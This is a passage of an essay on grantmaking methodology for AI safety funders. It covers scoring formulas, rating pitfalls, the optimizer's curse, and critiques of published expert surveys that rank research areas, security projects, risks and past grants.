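Suppose a funder rates four criteria, and each rating has a correlation of 0.2 with results (v) and 0.3 with each of the other ratings (c). The average of the four ratings then correlates with results at 0.29. If the halo effect raises c to 0.8, that correlation falls to 0.22, and the funder gains almost nothing from using four ratings instead of one.

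The exact weights often matter little. If two criteria are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first one double correlates at 0.8 with a total that counts the second one double. If the criteria correlate at 0.5, the two totals correlate at 0.93, but if the criteria correlate at −0.5, the totals correlate at only 0.5. The weights therefore matter most when a funder is choosing between finalists. Criteria can easily be negatively correlated on a shortlist, since a weak team usually gets that far only if it has an excellent idea.

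### Three proposals and four criteria

Suppose the lie detector proposal is competing with two others. One would replicate an older detection method that has a known weakness on advanced systems. In the other, a less experienced team would study how models learn to hide what they know.

Before adding the ratings, the funder should standardise each one by subtracting the average rating for its criterion and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose ratings for three of the criteria average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and ratings for relevance average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because reviewers are reluctant to give anything other than a 2. The standardised values are in brackets.

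| Proposal | Sound experiment | Ability to deliver | Relevance to advanced AI | Need for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 2 (−0.5) | 3 (+0.5) | 2 (0) | 3 (+0.5) |
| Replication | 4 (+1.5) | 3 (+0.5) | 1 (−2) | 4 (+1.5) |
| Study of hiding | 3 (+0.5) | 2 (−0.5) | 3 (+2) | 3 (+0.5) |

Multiplying each standardised value by its weight and adding the results gives these scores:

| Rule | Lie detector | Replication | Study of hiding |
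|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.38 | **0.63** |
| Relevance 40%, the others 20% each | 0.10 | −0.10 | **0.90** |
| Relevance 10%, the others 30% each | 0.15 | **0.85** | 0.35 |
| Raw ratings added up | 10 | **12** | 11 |

The raw totals put the replication first. They appear to treat all four criteria equally, but relevance ratings vary half as much as the others and so have half as much influence, as if relevance had about 14% of the weight. Standardising the ratings corrects this, but it can exaggerate small differences if the proposals really were about equally relevant. The funder should calculate the averages and standard deviations from several rounds, so that a proposal's score depends less on who else applied.

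If the other three criteria have equal weights, the study of hiding scores higher than the lie detector whenever relevance has any weight, and higher than the replication whenever relevance has more than 20%. The committee can therefore discuss whether relevance deserves more or less than 20% instead of arguing about exact weights.

Separating the ratings from the weights can also help people who disagree about values. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping attackers, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the ballistics experts to rate bullets on those points only. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted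 the points equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and all sides accepted it. Similarly, a donor can decide how much weight to give relevance while machine-learning researchers rate the experiments.

### Weights without results

Without measured results, an AI safety funder can't check whether the weights in its formula work. Dawes discusses a similar problem in graduate admissions, where a school wants students who will flourish over a whole career, which nobody can assess until decades later. He argues that if the school knows which qualities help, it should add them up rather than rely on intuition. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts can set the weights when data are lacking, preferably by averaging several opinions.

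This is reasonable advice, but the studies behind it all checked predictions against a measured result. The gain in consistency is the benefit most likely to carry over. A formula gives two proposals with the same ratings the same score, regardless of who attends the meeting or what they read beforehand. Comparing judges with models of those judges gives a rough idea of how much consistency helps. In Dawes's four comparisons, replacing the judges with the models raised the correlation with the measured result by 0.03 to 0.17.

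Consistency can even do harm if the criteria are wrong. A committee whose judgements vary from week to week will sometimes fund a good project that scores poorly on its criteria, while a funder that follows a formula will reject that kind of project every time.

Simple formulas work with a wide range of weights, but only if each criterion counts in the right direction. Everyone agrees that good school grades count in an applicant's favour, but people in AI safety disagree about whether it is good that an AI company wants to use a project's results. The company's interest may mean that the work will make its systems safer, or that it will help the company build more powerful systems sooner. Equal weights don't resolve this disagreement, so the funder has to settle it by argument before adding up the scores.

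A formula is easier to justify for a first screen, where it only has to identify the applications with almost no chance. At the University of Oregon, a formula based on test scores and grades would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee rejected, and none of those it accepted. Dawes later told the committee that he was using such a screen, but he secretly let through applicants who had failed it and seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The committee's own decisions may have been wrong, though. *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) also recommends using a formula to narrow the field before people make the final choice.

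### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which people should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare.

A "broken leg" is a fact that anyone can check, that the formula leaves out, and that almost decides the outcome. If the leader of the lie-detector team has just accepted a job elsewhere, the grantmaker should overrule a high score. A bad feeling about the team is a weaker reason to do so. It may reflect something real, but it may also repeat a doubt that has already lowered the team's rating for ability to deliver.

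People are too quick to decide that a case is an exception to a formula. Dawes and colleagues reported that in the few settings where researchers had shown experts a formula's answer and let them change it, the experts did worse than the formula. In one experiment, people had to pick which baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the league had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

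Experts have done better when they had information that the formula lacked. In one study, intensive-care doctors who had examined their patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system did. Dawes and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the doctors were better at combining information, and that a later version of the system outperformed such judgements. They would rather add the missing information to the formula than let people adjust its predictions. But in a study of business forecasting, where managers had inside information, the researchers recommended giving equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's.

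Grantmakers often hear things about a team that don't appear on the application form. A funder could use this knowledge by asking them for an overall rating after they have rated everything else, as Kahneman's army interviewers did, and counting it in the total as one more criterion. To overrule the total, a grantmaker should have to name the fact that justifies doing so. If she finds such a fact in a third of all proposals, she is probably treating ordinary doubts as reasons to overrule the score.

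### Getting people to use a formula

Formulas have been unpopular for as long as psychologists have studied them. One hospital stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of nobody who had found a clinician who did better. A dean replied "Twice nothing is nothing" after Dawes presented evidence that a formula's predictions of student success correlated with results at 0.4, compared with 0.2 for a committee's predictions.

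In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction algorithm aversion. They asked participants to choose whether their earnings would depend on a formula's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the formula forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. Participants seemed to forgive an error by a person more readily than the same error by a formula.

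The same researchers reported a partial remedy in 2018. People were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made more accurate forecasts as a result. They were about as willing to use it when they could adjust the forecasts only slightly as when they could adjust them a lot.

A funder could therefore let its committee move any score by a small fixed amount. With equal weights and a limit of 0.1, the committee could reorder nearly tied proposals but couldn't lift the replication, at 0.38, above the study of hiding, at 0.63. Dietvorst and his colleagues studied individuals making forecasts rather than committees awarding grants, so members might still resent the limit. But letting the committee adjust scores slightly is probably better than having it quietly abandon the formula.

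### Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who choose between whole problems or agendas often multiply instead of adding. The usual rule is importance × tractability × neglectedness. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has popularised a version in which the units cancel:

- Importance is the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the number of percentage points solved for each 1% increase in resources.
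- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done by an extra dollar. Another $1 million increases the resources of an agenda that already receives $100 million a year by 1%, but increases those of an agenda that receives $10 million by 10%. If the two agendas are equally important and tractable, the money does ten times as much good in the second.

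In the everyday sense, tractability means progress per extra dollar, which already depends on how much other funders are spending. Multiplying it by neglectedness therefore counts the same advantage twice. Reviewers need to know which definition of tractability they are using.

A bigger problem arises when funders multiply ratings instead of real quantities, as a 2025 survey of AI safety experts did with importance and tractability. The ranking can then depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose agenda A gets 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, while B gets 4 and 3.7. On a scale from 1 to 5, A scores higher, by 15 to 14.8. If the funder renumbers the same five steps from 0 to 4, every rating falls by one and B scores higher, by 8.1 to 8, although nobody's opinion has changed.

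| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Product, scale of 1 to 5 | 5 × 3 = **15** | 4 × 3.7 = 14.8 |
| Product, scale of 0 to 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 2.7 = **8.1** |
| Sum, scale of 1 to 5 | 5 + 3 = **8** | 4 + 3.7 = 7.7 |
| Sum, scale of 0 to 4 | 4 + 2 = **6** | 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 |

The option with the highest product changes, while A stays ahead by 0.3 on the sum. Multiplying makes sense only if zero on the scale means none at all and a rating of 4 means twice as much as a 2. Reviewers who rate importance 4 out of 5 seldom mean anything that precise. Adding assumes only that each step on a scale is worth the same as every other step.

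Adding points is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them if each extra point means ten times as much importance or tractability. On such a scale, A's lead of 0.3 points would mean that it is about twice as valuable as B. The scale also allows for the possibility that some problems may be thousands of times more important than others, which a plain 1-to-5 scale hides.

The argument for multiplying is that some weaknesses make a proposal's strengths irrelevant. An extremely important problem on which nobody can make progress isn't worth funding, but adding the ratings would still give it a fairly high score. In less extreme cases, the two methods usually produce similar rankings. In an experiment that Dawes describes, researchers assigned values to ellipses using a rule that multiplied their size, shape and shade of grey together in pairs. Adding the three features with equal weights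 produced scores that correlated with those values at 0.97. A practical compromise is to reject proposals that fail a minimum condition and add up the ratings for each of the others. The replication might well be rejected for its rating of 1 for relevance.

### Estimates in real units

Another option is to drop the ratings and estimate the quantities themselves. Muehlhauser lists breaking a problem into parts that are easier to estimate among the techniques with at least some research support. For the lie detector, the grantmaker might reason as follows, with invented numbers:

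- There is a 40% chance that the detector works on today's models.
- If it does, there is a 10% chance that it also works on much more advanced systems.
- If it does, there is a 25% chance that a leading developer relies on it.
- In that case it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

Multiplying the four together gives a risk reduction of one in a million for $300,000, or $3 billion per percentage point. Unlike a score of 0.13, this figure can be compared with the cost per percentage point of a project of a different kind or size. The calculation also shows assumptions that would be hidden in a rating, so a colleague who thinks the 10% should be 1% can say so and recalculate the cost per percentage point as $30 billion.

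The grantmaker has very little evidence for these numbers. If each could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the answer could be nine times too high or too low, so the cost might be anything from about $330 million to $27 billion per percentage point. The calculation also covers only one way for the grant to matter. It leaves out the value of training three researchers, and the risk that a company trusts the detector too much and releases a dangerous model.

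David Denkenberger and colleagues published a much more elaborate model in 2022. It compared AI safety with work on resilient foods, which are foods such as mushrooms that people could produce without sunlight after a nuclear war. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model many times with different combinations. The model gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety. Reversing that result required setting three to five of the most important inputs to pessimistic values at once.

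Denkenberger helped found an organisation that works on resilient foods, so a donor has good reason to check the model. Because its assumptions are explicit, the donor can change them and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a statement that resilient foods seem more promising. But the 99% is conditional on the model's structure and doesn't include the chance that the authors left out something important. They acknowledged that uncertainty about their models and theories significantly reduced their overall confidence.

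### One model or several perspectives

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (Karnofsky, 2014) describes two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, the thinker relies on a single chain of estimates, breaking the decision into key questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the thinker draws a conclusion from each of several perspectives and weighs these conclusions against each other. One perspective might be a detailed cost-effectiveness model, and another a rough observation that similar plans have usually failed.

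Sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers treat extreme claims very differently. Suppose an uncertain argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another. A sequence thinker who gives the argument only a 1% chance of being right would still judge the first cause to be about a thousand times better. A cluster thinker limits the influence of any argument this uncertain, so a claimed factor of 100,000 would count for no more than a factor of ten.

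The argument for cluster thinking is that it helps protect against mistakes nobody has noticed. A model with ten inputs can give an absurd answer because one input is badly wrong or an important one is missing. Experience with similar projects and the opinions of sceptical experts may reflect the missing factor even if nobody can name it. The most impressive estimates also deserve the most suspicion, because the top-ranked proposals are often those with the largest errors in their favour.

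However, some options are thousands of times better than others, and a funder who limits the weight of every surprising argument would miss them. Arguments that looked extreme at the time persuaded some donors to support AI safety long before it was a conventional cause. The encyclopaedia entry *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* notes that sequence thinking also makes assumptions transparent, so people can find exactly where they disagree. Karnofsky observes that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply than cluster thinkers, who start with reasonable views and improve less with study. He prefers sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for deciding what to do.

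That division of labour seems sensible for AI safety, where the inputs are so uncertain. However, if committee members weigh several perspectives in their heads, they bring back the inconsistency that formulas remove. The committee could instead set a rule in advance. For example, it might fund a proposal only if at least two of three measures meet a stated threshold: the cost-effectiveness estimate, the total from the criteria, and the record of similar projects. An enormous cost-effectiveness estimate would then not be enough on its own to get a proposal funded.

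## What AI safety experts' ratings of agendas and grants show

Scoring formulas need ratings, and several groups have collected them from AI safety experts. Some groups asked about research areas or risks, and others asked about grants that a foundation had already made. None could compare the ratings with results, but they published enough detail to show how closely the experts agreed and how much each ranking depends on a few people's answers.

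### A ranking of research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, leaving out policy and governance. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written leading papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area.

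Respondents marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** resolving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

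To rank the areas, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability and called the product "promise". These are the top five, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
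| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Renumbering the scale from 0 to 4 changes only some of the lower ranks, even though multiplying ratings can make a ranking depend on how the scale is numbered. The small number of raters matters much more. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had ticked "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have come third.

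Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The mathematical theory of deep learning came near the bottom.

Raters agreed most about five areas, all in the top fifteen: agent oversight, evaluation methods, the security of systems with several agents, ways of detecting hidden abilities, and testing and applying interpretability methods, which study a model's inner workings. Some of this agreement is an effect of the scale, because when nine people's ratings average 4.67 out of 5, hardly any of the nine can have given a low score.

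Experts disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures. The twelve raters gave this area an average tractability score of 3.33, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so some must have thought $10 million would achieve a lot and others very little. A funder who saw only the average would probably conclude that experts thought the area was mediocre. Interpretability experts also disagreed about analysing individual features and circuits inside models, although they agreed about testing and applying their methods.

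A ranking of areas is hard to apply to a particular proposal. The lie detector could count as a test for deception (ranked third), an application of interpretability (13th), or "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows (39th). The grantmaker faced the same difficulty when she chose a reference class. Even if she settles on one area, she can't tell from its rating whether this team's experiment is any good.

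O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of their ranking because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability, so an area's absence doesn't mean that experts had a low opinion of it. The omitted areas included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research.

### How the questions shape the ranking

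The tractability question favours work that shows results quickly. The word "measurable" probably helps evaluation research in particular, because such research produces measurements. A theorist might make real progress in two years without producing anything measurable.

The $10 million limit hurts the ranking of security work most. Access control (restricting who can use or alter a model) scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and came 44th. With a tractability score of 4.25, it would have tied for third. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this problem, list such areas separately, and recommend larger, two-to-five-year programmes for AI-specific security.

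A budget of $10 million over two years is generous for a small funder, but Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much in August 2026 alone. A funder of that size needs to know what $100 million over five years could do, and the ranking might have looked quite different if the survey had used that budget.

The two questions are also poorly matched, because importance is about solving a problem completely and putting the solution to use, while tractability is only about making noticeable progress. An area can therefore get a high product because a full solution would be valuable and $10 million would pay for a visible first step, even if that step prevents no harm by itself. The product would be more meaningful if experts instead estimated what share of the problem the money would solve.

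The definition of severe harm is so broad that research that would prevent an accident with 200 deaths can get the same importance rating as research that would prevent human extinction. A funder mainly concerned with extinction would need to ask experts a different question.

The choice of respondents may also have raised the scores. The survey asked specialists to rate the categories they knew best, and many of them had chosen their subject because they thought it mattered. Because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions.

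### The optimizer's curse

Even if every rating were free of bias, the areas at the top of the ranking would probably be overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero. The estimate of each is right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of one point. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will expect an average value of 0.85 and get zero, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

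The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others, because it can rank first without being overestimated. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced some wrong simulation figures in the original paper, but this pattern remained. Disappointment should therefore be greatest when the options are close in value and the estimates are noisy.

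The survey shows signs of this kind of noise. Eight of the 76 areas had only three importance ratings each, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Averages of three ratings vary a lot by chance, so they tend to end up at the extremes. But noise may not be the whole explanation. Four of the five low-ranked areas belong to the theory of deep learning, and the same three people may have rated them all and had a low opinion of the subject.

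Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The simplest version estimates how much the options really differ, then shrinks each estimate towards the average.

### Shrinking the survey's scores

The grantmaker shrank her estimate for the lie detector according to how well her intuitions predicted results. For a survey average, the right amount of shrinkage depends on the number of raters, n:

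**weight on an area's own average = A / (A + B / n)**

B is the variance among different people's ratings of the same area. A is the variance among the average ratings the areas would get from a very large panel of similar experts. The rest of the weight goes to the average rating across all areas.

The published results are enough for a rough estimate of A and B for importance:

1. The 76 areas' importance scores have an average of 3.82 and a variance of 0.44.
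2. O'Brien and colleagues give the variance among raters for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the least. Pooling these gives 1.41 for B, a standard deviation of 1.19 points.
3. With that much disagreement and so few raters per area, chance alone would give the 76 averages a variance of about 0.26.
4. Subtracting this from 0.44 leaves about 0.17 for A, a standard deviation of 0.42.

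On these figures, about 60% of the variance in the published importance scores is noise. An area's own average gets a weight of 0.27 with three raters and 0.53 with nine, and the average of all areas gets the rest. The two weights are equal at about eight raters.

The corrected score is 3.82 + 0.27 × (5.00 − 3.82) = 4.14 for the top area and 3.82 + 0.53 × (4.67 − 3.82) = 4.27 for agent oversight, so the two swap ranks. Their tractability scores are almost equal, but fewer people rated the top area, so shrinking those scores as well would widen agent oversight's lead.

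The table shows how the correction affects a selection of areas with high importance scores.

| Research area | Raters | Published importance | Corrected importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.27 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.19 |
| Security of systems with several agents | 7 | 4.57 | 4.17 |
| Predicting which new abilities emerge | 3 | 5.00 | 4.14 |
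| Access control | 4 | 4.75 | 4.13 |

The change at the top isn't certain. The estimate of B comes from the extremes, which include twice as many areas of strong disagreement as of strong agreement, so the typical disagreement is probably smaller. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026) asked experts to rate security projects on a five-point scale and found an average standard deviation of 0.89. Using 0.89 instead of 1.19, and recalculating A to match, gives 4.47 for agent oversight and 4.44 for the published winner. Below about 0.83, the published winner ranks first again.

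Agent oversight's lead would be weak evidence even if 1.19 were exactly right. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a very large panel would have only about a 60% chance of rating agent oversight above the published winner. A funder could reasonably treat all five areas in the table as tied on importance and choose between them by the quality of the proposals it receives.

Different people rated different areas, so shrinkage can't fully separate a good area from a generous group of raters. O'Brien and colleagues could have asked everyone to rate the same few areas, which would have shown who gave high scores to everything.

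### Ratings of AI security projects

Gekker and colleagues ranked projects to protect AI systems from theft and attack, and to limit the harm that AI systems could do in cyberattacks. They first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts. Merging duplicates left 68 projects.

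They then replaced the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that raters had seen for each score. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

**cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

A project keeps its full importance if nobody else is working on it, but if nine groups already are, an additional group gets credit for only a tenth of that importance. This assumes that all the groups contribute equally to a fixed benefit, regardless of their size or competence.

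The method ranks projects very differently by importance than by cost-effectiveness. The project with the highest average importance, 46.89, was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of security guidance and training materials, whose importance was only 8.75.

The new scale fits the view that a few projects matter far more than the rest, but it gives each rating of 5 enormous influence. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to reconstruct some individual ratings. Of the twelve people who rated the collection of materials, exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its average importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to 0.33, and it would have dropped from first place to outside the top ten.

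The deterrence strategy's position is almost as fragile. Nine people rated it, and four gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the strategy would have fallen from first to seventh for importance.

Gekker and colleagues disclose several conflicts of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They acknowledge that adopting their recommendations could expand the market for both companies. The projects ranked second and third by cost-effectiveness score were protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for expert security testing, both close to what Irregular sells.

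This doesn't show that the scores are biased. Outside experts rated the projects' importance and effort, and RAND, the research institute that employed several of the authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. But Irregular's staff helped design the method and conduct the early interviews, so a funder considering one of these projects should get another opinion from someone with no financial interest in it.

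Agreement between separate panels is more convincing than the exact order on either list. Both studies rated confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect models and data while in use, as important but difficult. In the first survey it scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. At the security workshop it came fourth for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. A funder that can afford a long, expensive programme therefore has some reason to look into it, even though it came 23rd in the first survey.

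### Ratings of risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel of 272 experts. In late 2025 the experts rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their answers.

If governments and companies continued as they were, the panel expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. On average, its members gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms.

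The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is fairly narrow because so many people took part. It shows how precisely the study measured the average opinion of experts like these, but that opinion could still be badly wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, and note that the different kinds of catastrophe on their scale may not be equally bad.

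The study comes closest to measuring tractability in its second scenario. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a scenario where organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. Even then, the panel put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

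Competition isn't on this second list, so the panel thought practical measures could cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 10% or less. A funder might therefore look for projects in this area, but the study doesn't show which measures would reduce the risk, what they would cost, or whether governments would adopt them without a grant.

### Comparing grants with each other

Experts can also compare specific grants, which are easier to picture than whole research areas. In 2022 Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, asked six people to compare nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. He describes the results in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*.

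Participants estimated how much good each grant had done compared with the others, allowing for what would have happened without it. They gave 90% intervals, such as "this grant was 2 to 10 times as valuable as that one". Relative estimates don't require a common unit such as deaths prevented. They may also remain useful if people change their minds about how valuable the long-term future is.

Most participants estimated the grants' values in two ways. In one, they compared pairs of grants in an app, which calculated the values from their answers. In the other, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and compared those reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

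Often, the two 90% intervals that the same person gave for the same grant didn't overlap, so at least one of them must have missed the true value. If someone's 90% intervals are accurate, only one in ten should miss, so at most a fifth of the pairs should fail to overlap. Sempere thought the estimates were generally too narrow. He also hadn't made it clear whether participants should estimate the grants' actual or expected value.

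Participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and made a best guess. In one extreme case, a participant gave 71% of the total value to a grant for GovAI's research on the global politics of AI at Oxford University. That was more than three times the share they gave to the next best grant.

About a month after the first estimates, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates. The new intervals mostly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement because they were often very wide. For the first grant in the results, the narrowest of the six intervals ran from 48 to 90, the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, and another from −16 to 54. All six contain the numbers from 48 to 54, but one participant thought the grant might be almost worthless and another thought it might have done harm.

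Even close agreement would have been weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. Sempere had chosen participants from among friends, colleagues and their contacts, picking people whose judgement he trusted, and had given them all the same briefing, which contained some of his own opinions. During the discussion, participants may have learned relevant facts from each other, or they may have deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Either would make the estimates more similar, but only learning relevant facts would reliably make them more accurate.

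Sempere calls the agreement a weak positive sign and suggests asking a separate group to rate the same grants. If the second group reached similar conclusions without hearing from the first, the method would at least be reliable.

The exercise took an estimated 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including the organiser's time. Sempere guessed that evaluating 300 to 1,000 grants a year this way would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 people working full time. This time would cost little compared with grants of $100,000 or more. The method seems most useful for finding where grantmakers disagree, since a participant who gives a grant 71% of the total value can explain why to one who gives it 5%.

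### Checking an explicit model

For important decisions, Sempere prefers a model that spells out how a grant could reduce risk. As an example, he made a quick estimate for GovAI with these inputs:

- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens
- a 90% chance that the company DeepMind builds it, if it happens in Britain
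- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI.

The reduction in risk should be 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The post gives 8.1 basis points, exactly half as much, probably because it also multiplies by the initial 50%. That is a mistake, because the rise from 50% to 55% already takes the starting point into account.

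A second version of the model uses ranges instead of single numbers, and it also appears to contain an error. The post gives the result as 52 basis points, and later as 72. With the type of distribution the software uses, the four ranges average roughly 9%, 25%, 90% and 2.7%. Multiplying these gives about 5 basis points, so the published figure of 52 seems to be around ten times too high.

The mistakes don't change Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. He uses another writer's estimate that reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $100 million to $1 billion. Even a reduction of 5 basis points would then be worth at least $500 million, far more than GovAI's budget.

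The model states its inputs, so a reader with a calculator can find these errors in a few minutes, whereas nobody could find a similar error behind a participant's judgement that the Oxford grant produced 71% of the total value. Stating the inputs helps only if someone checks them, so a funder should ask a second person to recalculate any estimate that affects a large grant.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs may be wrong. The most important input is the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mostly on former GovAI leader Allan Dafoe's senior role in strategy and governance at DeepMind. He calls this approach very crude and says a better estimate could be anywhere from below 0.5 points to above 5. At 0.5 points, with his other inputs unchanged, the benefit would fall from 16 basis points to 1.6.

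### Putting a price on a researcher

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare a much wider range of things. He received 61 responses and kept 50, mostly rejecting people who failed a comprehension question. He measures everything against one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS.

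One item was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. By the median answer, a new researcher was worth $125,000. Answers varied widely, and Alexander recommends using the results only as a very rough starting point. Weighting respondents by experience, or by how much he trusted them, made little difference.

A commenter noted that $100,000, the rounded figure Alexander used, is four or five times what it costs to add one person to a MATS cohort, which seems to suggest that MATS should expand. Another commenter objected that the next person admitted would probably be weaker than the typical graduate, and that other people had already paid for much of the preparation needed to get into the programme. A funder considering an expansion needs to know about the additional graduates it would produce, but the survey asked about a typical graduate.

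Comparing the answers can also expose results that are hard to believe. The median respondent valued a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy about as much as $8.1 million in a good grantmaker's hands, or as 13 technical AI academics. One commenter found this far too low for a government that can impose rules on all the leading AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. A third thought the disagreement was mostly about what "5%" meant, and that almost any clarification would change the answer greatly.

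## Forecasting what a grant will achieve and pooling the forecasts

A funder can eventually check a forecast against what happened, which nobody could do with the experts' ratings of agendas and old grants. For example, if a grantmaker gives a 60% chance that the lie-detector team publishes by the end of 2027, the funder will know by then whether it did. A funder that records enough forecasts can measure how well its grantmakers forecast, and can use a rule to combine several people's forecasts.

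### Writing questions that will have answers

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, collected forecasts from its grantmakers. The internal write-up for each grant had an optional section where the grantmaker could predict an event by a given date, with a probability, and later mark the prediction true, false or not assessed. For example, one grantmaker gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018. The form included advice to look through the write-up for expectations and worries to turn into predictions.

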